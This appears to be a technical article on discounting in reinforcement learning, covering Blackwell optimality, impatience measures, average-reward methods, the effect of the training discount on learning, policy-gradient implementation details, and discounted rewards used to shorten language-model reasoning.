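*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of tie-breaking to train language models to give shorter answers. A Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest answers among the policies with the highest chance of success. With a lower γ, the optimal policy can be less accurate because shorter answers are discounted less. Suppose one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time after 200 steps and another succeeds 70 per cent of the time after 50. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.9991.

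Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist if the number of states is infinite. In the task with a single reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as long as the agent waits, an agent with γ = 0.99 should collect the reward at its ninth or tenth value. With γ = 0.9999, it should wait for the 99th or 100th. No policy is best for all γ near 1, and an agent that always prefers to wait longer never collects anything, which Hutter describes by saying that immortal agents are lazy.

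### The fruit tree under two shapes

With the weights (t + 1)γ^t, selling the potted tree is still worth 5, because the first weight is 1. Planting is worth 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − γ)² − 1. Planting is better when 1/(1 − γ)² is above 6, which happens when γ is above about 0.59. With the weights γ^t, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. The table gives the normalised returns.

| γ | Selling, γ^t | Planting, γ^t | Selling, (t + 1)γ^t | Planting, (t + 1)γ^t |
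|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.9999 |

At γ = 0.7 the two agents make opposite choices. As γ approaches 1, both agents' normalised returns approach the average reward, which is 1 for planting and 0 for selling. Both thresholds follow from the same condition. For any weights with sum W, selling is worth 5w_0 and planting is worth W − w_0, so planting is better when the present step has less than a sixth of the total weight.

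The two shapes can still lead to different choices about rewards that don't affect the average. Suppose the agent can have a bonus of 2 at step 0 or a bonus of 1.5 at step 1, and picks the same fruit either way. Under γ^t it takes the bonus of 2 for every γ. Under (t + 1)γ^t it compares 2 with 3γ, so it waits for the smaller bonus whenever γ is above 2/3, including when γ is very close to 1. Two very patient agents can therefore behave differently, though the differences are negligible compared with the whole stream of fruit.

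### Measuring impatience by the changes between steps

Renault and Venel (2012), in *A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this agreement about long-run reward extends to a very wide class of weights. With p_t for the normalised weight at step t, they define the impatience of a weighting as

I = |p_1 − p_0| + |p_2 − p_1| + |p_3 − p_2| + ...

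If the weights never rise, their total change equals the first weight, which is 0.10 for the normalised weights γ^t with γ = 0.9. The normalised weights t γ^t rise from 0 to about 0.0387 at steps 9 and 10 and then fall towards 0, so their total change is twice the peak, or about 0.077.

| Weights | Mean delay | Impatience I |
|---|---|---|
| γ^t, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 0.10 |
| t γ^t, γ = 0.9 | 19 | 0.077 |
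| γ^t, γ = 0.95 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 1 for the first 19 steps, then 0 | 9 | 0.053 |
| 1/(1 + t)² | infinite | 0.61 |

Multiplying γ^t by t makes the agent more patient by this measure, but raising γ to get the same mean delay makes it even more patient. The last row shows that a long mean delay doesn't guarantee low impatience.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, dropping the first reward and moving the others one step earlier changes the normalised return by at most I, because each remaining reward only exchanges its weight for the neighbouring one. Moving the rewards by j steps changes the return by at most jI. Replacing every reward with the mean of itself and the next m − 1 rewards is the same as averaging over moves of 0 to m − 1 steps, so it changes the return by at most (m − 1)I/2. If this bound is small and every m consecutive rewards have a mean close to some number g, the return must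 also be close to g, whatever the shape of the weights.

For example, an agent that alternates between picking and resting receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any two consecutive rewards average 1/2, so the normalised return is within I/2 of 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the normalised return is 0.526 with weights γ^t and 0.499 with weights t γ^t.

It isn't enough for each weight to be small. Renault and Venel give a weight of 1/n to every second step, n times in all, and 0 to the other steps. Each weight is tiny when n is large, but the weights keep alternating between 0 and 1/n, so I is 2. With the alternating rewards, the return is 1 or 0 depending on which steps get the nonzero weights.

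Their general result is that every Markov decision process with finitely many states has what they call a general uniform value. This is a number v* for each starting state, with two properties:

- For any margin ε, there is a level of impatience below which the best normalised return is within ε of v*, whatever the shape of the weights.
- At low enough impatience, a single strategy comes within ε of v* under all such weightings, so the agent doesn't need to know which of them applies.

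With finitely many actions, v* is the best average reward. The theorem also allows infinitely many actions, although there may then be no best policy. In one of Renault and Venel's examples, the agent waits in a state that gives no reward. At every step it chooses a number α between 0 and 1/2, then moves with probability α to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and with probability α² to one that gives −1 forever. Otherwise it stays. A smaller α makes the agent more likely to end up in the good state, but with α = 0 it never leaves. Here v* is 1, which no policy reaches. With weights γ^t, the best normalised return is only about 0.77 for γ = 0.99 and 0.97 for γ = 0.9999. How patient an agent must be for the theorem to be useful therefore depends heavily on the task.

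### Reward sequences that never settle

Hutter keeps the weights fixed and lets the agent grow older, rather than making the weights more patient on a fixed task as Renault and Venel do. He proved that if the average of the first m rewards converges as m grows, and the normalised return from step k onwards converges as k grows, the two limits are equal. The weights are clock-anchored, have a finite sum and never increase. The rewards can be any bounded sequence, including one that no task with finitely many states would produce.

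Whether the average reward and the discounted value settle together depends on how the agent's horizon grows with age. Hutter measures the horizon by dividing all the remaining weight by the current weight. This gives a constant 1/(1 − γ) for geometric weights, and n + 2 at step n for the weights 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)). If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value settles whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average settles whenever the discounted value does. The weights 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) meet both conditions, so either both quantities settle or neither does.

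The table shows the long-run behaviour for three sequences made of alternating runs of 1s and 0s.

| Lengths of the runs | Average reward | Value under γ^t, γ = 0.9 | Value under 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1/2 | moves between 0.47 and 0.53 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 1/2 | moves between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | moves between 1/3 and 2/3 | moves between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | moves between 1/3 and 2/3 |

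The geometric agent looks about ten steps ahead at any age, so once the runs are longer than that, it often sees only 1s or only 0s. The agent in the last column looks about as far ahead as it has lived. In the second row, that distance covers more and more runs as the agent ages. In the third row, each run is about as long as all the earlier ones combined, so the agent never looks far enough ahead for the runs to average out. Weights such as 1/(k (ln k)²), where k is the agent's age, have a horizon that grows roughly as k ln k, faster than the age itself. This horizon covers more and more runs even when they double in length, so the discounted value settles at 1/2 although the average never does.

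Doubling runs also show that very patient agents can disagree about long-run reward. Suppose an agent must choose at the start between this sequence and a constant reward of 0.55. If it weights the first 2,047 steps equally, the sequence is worth 0.67, because a run of 1s has just ended, and the agent chooses the sequence. If it weights the first 1,023 steps equally, the sequence is worth only 0.33, and the agent chooses the constant reward. Under γ^t, the sequence's value also never settles as γ approaches 1, but it only moves between about 0.497 and 0.503, so the agent again chooses the constant reward. Both kinds of weights can have an impatience as close to 0 as one likes. Renault and Venel's theorem doesn't apply because an environment that produces such runs on its own needs infinitely many states to track their growing length.

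Hutter's condition that the weights never rise also matters. For rewards that alternate between runs of 1s and 0s, with run lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, he constructed weights that rise and fall with the runs and are high during the 0s. The discounted value then settles at about 0.18, while the average reward settles at 1/2.

Hutter prefers weights whose horizon grows with age, partly because of how they affect learning. Suppose an agent faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying an unfamiliar machine may mean a lower payout now, but the agent can use what it learns for as long as it plays. With a fixed γ, the horizon doesn't grow, which limits the benefit of learning, and Hutter cites results showing that even the best policy for such an agent can settle on an inferior machine forever. Under weights such as 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), the horizon and the benefit of learning both grow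 with age, and the agent eventually does as well as one that knew the machines from the start.

### The case for dropping discounting

A continuing task, such as managing a warehouse's stock, doesn't divide into separate episodes. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that agents in such tasks should maximise the average reward.

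Under the usual definition, the best discounted policy has the highest value in every state at once. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately, but a neural network of limited size can't represent every policy. Suppose it has to take the same action in two states. Going left is worth 10 in the first state and 2 in the second, while going right is worth 3 and 8. Neither policy is better in both states, so the definition can't be used to choose between them.

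One could rank policies by a weighted average of their values over the states. If each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it, the discount doesn't affect the ranking. For the agent that alternates between picking and resting, the two values under γ = 0.9 are 5.26 and 4.74. Their mean is 5, which is the average reward of 1/2 multiplied by the sum of the weights, 10. Naik and colleagues note that this works for any summable weights that depend only on delay. At a random moment in a long run, the expected reward at each later step is the average reward, so the weights only multiply it by their sum. Neither the shape of the weights nor how far they extend into the future affects this ranking, even if the agent is impatient.

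Common algorithms, however, choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than pursue this objective. In Naik and colleagues' example, going left brings a reward of 1 immediately and going right brings 2 later. Suppose both routes return to the start after five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth. Going right averages 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2, but these algorithms choose right only if 2γ⁴ is above 1, so γ must be above 0.84.

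The argument about ranking policies is weaker if the designer knows where the agent will start. The expected discounted return from there is a single number, which ranks all policies, including those that a small network can represent. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it gives too much weight to the early rewards of an agent that runs forever. That objection is reasonable for a warehouse, but it is a judgement about what the designer wants and doesn't show that discounting has no objective.

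*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives a plainer warning, using an agent that minimises cost. Reaching the goal takes five steps, which cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there is no cost afterwards. Staying away costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total cost is 15 for going and infinite for staying. But if γ is below about 0.916, staying has the lower discounted cost, so the agent never goes to the goal.

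### How close to 1 must γ be?

Discounting can handle these examples with a higher γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite task has a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy that is best under γ^t is also Blackwell optimal. A discounted method can therefore find a policy that has the best average reward and also takes early rewards into account. But the designer has to know the threshold, which depends on the task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites Schwartz's finding that discounted learning can miss the best policy for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1.

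In some tasks this does little harm. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 1 per step, while moving gives no reward for one step and then 1.001 per step forever. Moving is better only if γ is above about 0.999, but an agent that stays gets only 0.001 less reward per step in the long run.

In others the loss is large. Suppose an agent can stay at home and receive a reward of 0.5 per step, or try to cross a row of ten places to a region where it receives 1 per step forever. Each move forward succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends the agent back home. The crossing takes 2,046 steps on average, so the agent should attempt it only if γ is above about 0.9995. An agent with γ = 0.999 stays at home and gives up half of the best average reward. Each extra place roughly doubles the average crossing time.

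Allamigeon and colleagues report earlier proofs that in tasks with n states and random transitions, 1/(1 − γ) may have to be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million for 60 states. The work needed to solve a discounted problem grows with 1/(1 − γ), so choosing a γ that is certainly high enough can require a great deal of computation. Their paper gives tighter bounds on the threshold for tasks with whole-number rewards and transition probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator. Without such restrictions, no bound based on the number of states is possible. In the example with 1 and 1.001, replacing 1.001 with a number closer to 1 can move the threshold as close to 1 as one likes without adding a state. Allamigeon and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether any algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time.

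### Decisions that cannot be undone

Maximising the average directly avoids the choice of γ but makes it important to know which states the agent can reach. Once the agent has sold its tree, it can never get it back. The best average is 1 from the potted tree and 0 without a tree, so no single number describes the whole task. In place of the Bellman equation, there are two equations:

g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

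g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

The second maximum covers only the actions that achieve the first. For the potted tree, selling leads to an average reward of 0 and planting to an average of 1, so only planting achieves the first maximum. If we set h = 0 for the planted tree, the second equation becomes 1 + h = 0 + 0 for the potted one, so h = −1. This is the reward the agent loses by spending a step on planting.

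If the agent can get from every state to every other, the best average reward is the same from every starting state and the first equation is unnecessary. Such tasks are called communicating, and many learning methods assume the task is of this kind. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, do so to ensure that an exploring agent can't trap itself in a poor region. They consider the average reward "often too asymptotic" and aim for Blackwell optimality instead.

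Boone and Tuynman's algorithm estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience. It then keeps every policy whose average reward is tied or nearly tied for the best, and uses the bias and the later criteria to choose between them. The tolerance for a near-tie after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. They prove that the probability of recommending a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal shrinks to zero as t grows.

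The agent may never know that it has found the right policy, though. Suppose one policy has an average reward of 2, and another has worse early rewards but an average of 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The first is better if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly above 0. The agent can't distinguish these cases with any finite amount of noisy data. Boone and Tuynman show that an algorithm can stop with a guarantee only if a single policy satisfies the equations for both g and h, whether the aim is the best average or full Blackwell optimality. The lack of a guarantee may matter little in practice, since a very small θ takes a very long time to outweigh the early rewards.

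Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, drop the assumption that every state remains reachable. They argue that it fails in essentially any real system where some decisions can't be undone, as when a robot goes down a slope too steep to climb back up. Their method first divides the states into regions where the agent can move freely and states that it only passes through. It learns the best average reward for each region separately, while also learning whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it for a better one. Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates converge to the best average from every state, and that after a finite time the method produces policies that achieve it.

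The agent doesn't need to know the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance, but it does need to know which states each action can lead to. It may also need to learn from several separate runs, because a single run can't return to a region it has left for good. The basic method can perform poorly at first, because early rewards don't affect the long-run average. Yu and Heidt therefore added two more algorithms, which did better early on in their experiments. One estimates the bias using discounted values.

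## How does the discount affect learning when the task does not specify one?

An agent may learn better with discounted values even when its designer judges it by undiscounted reward. The designer uses an evaluation factor to score the finished policy, while the learning algorithm uses a training factor, γ, in its updates. For the simulated robots trained with γ = 0.99 and scored on their undiscounted total, the evaluation factor is 1.

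An agent that could calculate every value exactly would have no reason to use two different discount factors. But agents learn from limited data, and according to Moghimi and colleagues, one standard reason for discounting is that it generally reduces approximation errors and the variance caused by distant rewards.

### Less noise, shorter sight

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or leave it. Either way, 100 steps of random rewards follow, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent doesn't know that its choice has no effect on these later rewards, so it tries each option once and picks the one with the higher discounted total. Taking the 1 is right, but the random rewards can give leaving it the higher total.

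Now suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 at step 10, with the same random rewards. By the undiscounted score, it should wait for the 2. The table shows how often it chooses correctly.

| Training factor | 1 now or nothing | 1 now or 2 at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 54% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% |

A low discount factor removes most of the noise, which helps if the options differ early on, but it also removes the difference if they differ later. More data reduces the noise but not this bias towards the near future. After trying each option 100 times, an agent with a factor of 0.9 chooses the reward of 1 over nothing almost every time, but waits for the reward of 2 only 15 per cent of the time. With a factor of 0.99, it now chooses correctly 86 and 81 per cent of the time in the two tasks, compared with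 76 per cent without discounting.

Dewanto and Gallagher found a similar trade-off with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a table of action values. In a small navigation task, the agent needed a γ of at least about 0.83 to find the policy with the best average reward, but higher values slowed its learning.

### Errors that add up

A neural network may also be unable to represent the true values. Suppose this introduces an error of up to ε in each update. Each update also carries over γ times the error in the next state's value, so the total error in a value is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ..., or ε/(1 − γ). An agent that relies on these values can choose a slightly worse action at every step, and those losses also add up over the horizon. The standard bound on the total loss is 2γε/(1 − γ)².

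Lowering the training factor γ reduces this loss but makes the agent short-sighted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluation factor is γ_e, the loss from short-sightedness is at most 1/(1 − γ_e) − 1/(1 − γ). The table shows the sum of the two bounds for γ_e = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

| Training factor | Short sight | Errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 12 | 87 |
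| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 198 | 198 |

The sum is lowest at a discount factor of 0.96, so a designer who trusted these bounds would train with a lower factor than the one used for scoring. But the largest possible return is 100, so even a bound of 87 guarantees very little.

Petrik and Scherrer (2008) made this argument in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. Researchers had generally assumed that a lower γ speeds up the computation but worsens the solution. Petrik and Scherrer showed that it can significantly improve the solution in some problems, such as the video game Tetris. They recognised that the general bounds are too loose to explain the improvement fully, and derived tighter ones for tasks in which rewards are rare, as in Tetris.

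Adapting the table shows that rare rewards can favor a lower discount. If ε is only 0.001, the loss from errors is at most 19.8 at 0.99 and 1.2 at 0.96, so 0.99 has the lowest sum. But if a reward can arrive only at every tenth step, with the same ε, the loss from short sight is about a tenth as large, and 0.96 is again the best of the four, with a sum of about 8.7.

A far-sighted agent can also choose badly when its model of the task is inaccurate. Suppose the potted tree sells for 20, and a planted tree dies after each harvest with probability 0.1, so that planting brings 10 pieces of fruit on average and selling is better. An agent that has seen ten harvests without a death, which happens 35 per cent of the time, may conclude that the tree never dies. With γ = 0.99, it then values planting at 99 and plants, whereas with γ = 0.9 and the same mistaken model, it values planting at 9 and sells.

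*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) credits Nan Jiang and colleagues with suggesting in 2015 that agents plan with a lower γ when the model is based on little data. At γ = 0, the best action depends only on immediate rewards, so errors about what happens next can't affect it. As γ rises, the agent relies more on its model, so errors in the model affect its choices more.

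### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Amit and colleagues asked what exactly a lower training factor does to a learning algorithm. They studied temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of a state a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the learning rate. They proved that this update produces exactly the same sequence of values as an update with the higher factor γ_e and three changes:

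- multiply the rewards by γ_e/γ
- multiply the learning rate by γ/γ_e
- add a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ)

For the planted tree with γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the reward becomes 1.1 and λ is 0.05. Without the penalty, the value would settle at 1.1/0.01 = 110. The penalty subtracts 0.1V inside the brackets, so the value settles where 1.1 − 0.01V − 0.1V = 0, which gives V = 10, the ordinary value for γ = 0.9.

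Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser. It pulls estimates towards zero, so a few misleading observations distort them less. When values are stored in a table, the penalty applies to a state only when that state appears in the data, so it affects rarely visited states less. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data cover the states unevenly.

They tested this on 1,000 random tasks, each a 4 × 4 grid with one especially rewarding square. The program estimated the values of a policy that moves at random, using runs of 50 steps, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true values for γ = 0.99. With few runs, a training factor below 0.99 gave significantly better estimates. Lowering the factor helped less when the data were uneven, as predicted, but more when the agent moved slowly through the states, because a short run then represents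 the whole task poorly.

They also tried an L2 penalty, a common regulariser that penalises large parameters directly, with γ kept at 0.99. On the grids, it improved the estimates about as much as lowering γ did. When the program also had to improve its policy, the two methods again gave similar gains, and combining them could work better than either alone. An agent can therefore get much of the benefit without becoming short-sighted, which suggests that the benefit comes from regularisation rather than from caring less about the future.

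In their largest experiment, Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, for at most 200,000 steps. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and scored each final policy by its average undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower values were generally better, and they give γ = 0.8 on the four-legged Ant as an example. The L2 penalty, tested with γ = 0.999, did better than a lower γ on some robots and worse on others.

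This is good evidence that the best training factor depends on the amount of data. The score was always undiscounted, so a change in the designer's objective can't explain why the best γ changed. The experiments compare only geometric weights, so they test the effect of how far ahead the weights reach, but not the effect of their shape.

### How many samples does a long horizon need?

The cost of a high γ also appears in bounds on the amount of data an agent needs. Suppose a task has S states and A actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a simulator lets the agent try any action in any state. To find a policy whose discounted value is within ε of the best, the agent needs in the worst case a number of samples on the order of

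SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

leaving out logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation shows why the exponent is 3. With n samples per action, the agent's estimate of the next state's average value is off by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of that value. These errors add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The discounted sum of σ² can't exceed the variance of the whole return, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)², so the total error is about 1/((1 − γ)^1.5 √n). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the exponent of 3. The exponent would be 4 if σ could be as large as 1/(1 − γ) at every step, because the total error would then be about 1/((1 − γ)²√n).

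Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with ε fixed multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 1,000. This exaggerates the difference, because the largest possible return also rises from 10 to 100. If the agent may fall short of the best return by the same percentage in both cases, ε is ten times larger at 0.99, and the bound grows only tenfold.

The formula describes the hardest tasks, and many are easier. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a version of Q-learning by Devraj and Meyn for which the number of samples needed doesn't depend on γ for one type of task. The formula also assumes a table of values and a simulator, so it doesn't directly apply to neural networks or to an agent that has to explore. Finally, it concerns how close the agent comes to the best policy for the training factor, so learning that policy quickly is no advantage if it scores badly without discounting.

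### The factor that policy-gradient code leaves out

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the return. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) gives the standard formula for estimating this direction from a single run. For the action at step t, the algorithm takes the gradient of the logarithm of its probability and multiplies it by

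γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) r_(t+1) + γ^(t+2) r_(t+2) + ...

The exponents count from the start of the run. Most implementations, as Tang and colleagues observed, leave out the factor γ^t and multiply by

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...

Including the factor with γ = 0.99 would make an action at step 500 count for less than 1 per cent as much as one at step 0, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of a run.

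Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that if the update at step t omits the factor γ^t, the average update need not be the gradient of any function. For example, suppose an agent continues at step 0 with probability p and, if it does, collects a reward of 1 at step 1 with probability q. The discounted return is γpq, and its partial derivatives are γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. The common code omits the factor of γ at step 1, so it uses p instead of γp. In the gradient of any smooth function, the derivative of the p component with respect to q must equal the derivative of the q component with respect to p. Here these are γ and 1, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function when γ is below 1.

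The update still increases both probabilities, so this agent learns the right policy. The omission can do more harm if one parameter controls the actions in several states, as in a neural network. Suppose an agent goes left with the same probability p at step 0 and at step 10. Going left at step 0 adds 10 to the reward at step 10, and going left at step 10 subtracts 5 from it. Always going left is the best policy with or without discounting, because it earns a total of 5, or 1.74 when discounted with γ = 0.9. But the common update counts the gain as 10 × 0.9^10, or 3.49, and the loss as a full 5. It therefore lowers p until the agent never goes left, which is the worst policy under both measures. Nota and Thomas show that this can happen even when the agent calculates the average update exactly.

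The code nevertheless works well in many tasks, and Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, offer two explanations. If the real objective is undiscounted, its factor is 1^t, which is always 1, so the code leaves nothing out. The critic's γ then trades bias against variance and against the difficulty of representing the values. If the objective is discounted, they interpret the extra weight on later steps as an auxiliary task that can help the network learn. They report experiments that support both explanations. Neither guarantees that the code will work, since in the example with two left turns the update makes the undiscounted total worse as well.

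### Changing γ during training

If the best training factor depends on the amount of data, it makes sense to raise γ as data accumulate. Amit and colleagues report that Prokhorov and Wunsch showed the benefit of such a schedule in 1997, and that OpenAI used a similar one in 2018 for OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

Raising γ on a schedule does little for a program that can update its values exactly. For the planted tree with γ = 0.99, bringing the error down to 1 takes 459 updates when starting from 0 and 448 when starting from 10, the value for γ = 0.9. The benefit must therefore come mostly from elsewhere, such as less noise early on or a reasonable policy for collecting further data.

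Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver introduced a method in 2018 that adjusts γ automatically. The program updates its policy with the current γ, evaluates the new policy with a separate score, and calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed that score. This rate of change is called a meta-gradient because it concerns a setting of the learning algorithm rather than the policy itself. Amit and colleagues describe the method's improvement in performance as significant.

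Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a reward of 2 at step 10, and it waits with probability p. Its discounted return is 2γ^10 p + (1 − p), so an update changes p in proportion to 2γ^10 − 1. With γ = 0.9 this is −0.30, and the agent becomes less likely to wait. However, increasing p improves the undiscounted score, and raising γ would raise 2γ^10 − 1, so the meta-gradient is positive and the program increases γ. Once γ exceeds about 0.933, the updates make the agent more likely to wait.

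The program can find the training discount factor γ only because it has a separate score with its own discount factor. Without that score, it could raise γ simply because a higher γ makes positive returns look larger. The designer still has to choose the discount factor used in the score.

### Discounting in language-model training

When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. For mathematics problems, a program called a verifier typically gives a reward of 1 at the end if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Every answer has a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting. With γ = 1, the expected return is the model's accuracy.

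This does not reward brevity, although every token takes time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives a correct answer a reward of γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Here the discount reflects the designer's preference for shorter reasoning, whereas for the robots it was only an aid to learning.

Suppose a model can guess after 20 tokens and be right 60 per cent of the time, solve the problem in 300 tokens and be right 90 per cent of the time, or also check its work, which takes 400 tokens and raises the figure to 92 per cent. The table gives the expected returns.

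| γ | Guess | Solve | Solve and check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.920 | solve and check |
| 0.9999 | 0.599 | 0.873 | 0.884 | solve and check |
| 0.9995 | 0.594 | 0.775 | 0.753 | solve |
| 0.99 | 0.491 | 0.044 | 0.017 | guess |

Checking is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.9998. At 0.99, the usual value for robots, the model would do best to guess. At 0.9995, an extra 100 tokens must raise the probability of success by about 5 per cent of its current value to be worthwhile. On an easy problem this could mean going from 90 to 94.6 per cent, but on a hard one only from 20 to 21 per cent, so the discount discourages long answers less on hard problems.

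The researchers trained their models with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. If all the answers are correct, γ = 1 gives them the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With γ below 1, shorter correct answers get higher rewards. GRPO usually also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. A group of two correct answers, 100 and 200 tokens long, then gets scores of +1 and −1 whether γ is 0.999 or 0.9999, so even a very mild discount can strongly favour shorter answers.

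Too strong a push toward short responses can make the model stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, the researchers penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, which they updated at regular intervals. They also left the final answer and the reward for correct formatting undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

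The table shows results for three of the four main models. Length is the average number of tokens per response.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
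| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose in most rows. Responses from the fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, became 14 to 22 per cent shorter, with little loss of accuracy on any test.

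Accuracy stayed stable partly because of how the researchers chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest responses. The tests used other problems, so the result still shows that the models had been using tokens they didn't need. That doesn't mean a discount is always harmless. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

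The gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 14 to 19.3 per cent is less than two problems on average. The researchers also trained the models on the same number of tokens, so the discounted models could practise on more answers. This comparison is fair if computing power is the limit, but the extra practice may explain some of the improvement.

A suitable γ also depends on how long the answers are. A γ of 0.9999 reduces the reward for a correct 300-token answer by 3 per cent and for a correct 30,000-token answer by 95 per cent.

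The researchers point out that a small fixed penalty per token should also put accuracy first and length second. The two methods differ on problems the model can't solve. Under γ^K, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the discount doesn't directly discourage long failed attempts. A per-token penalty discourages them directly, which saves computing power but also rewards the model for giving up early.
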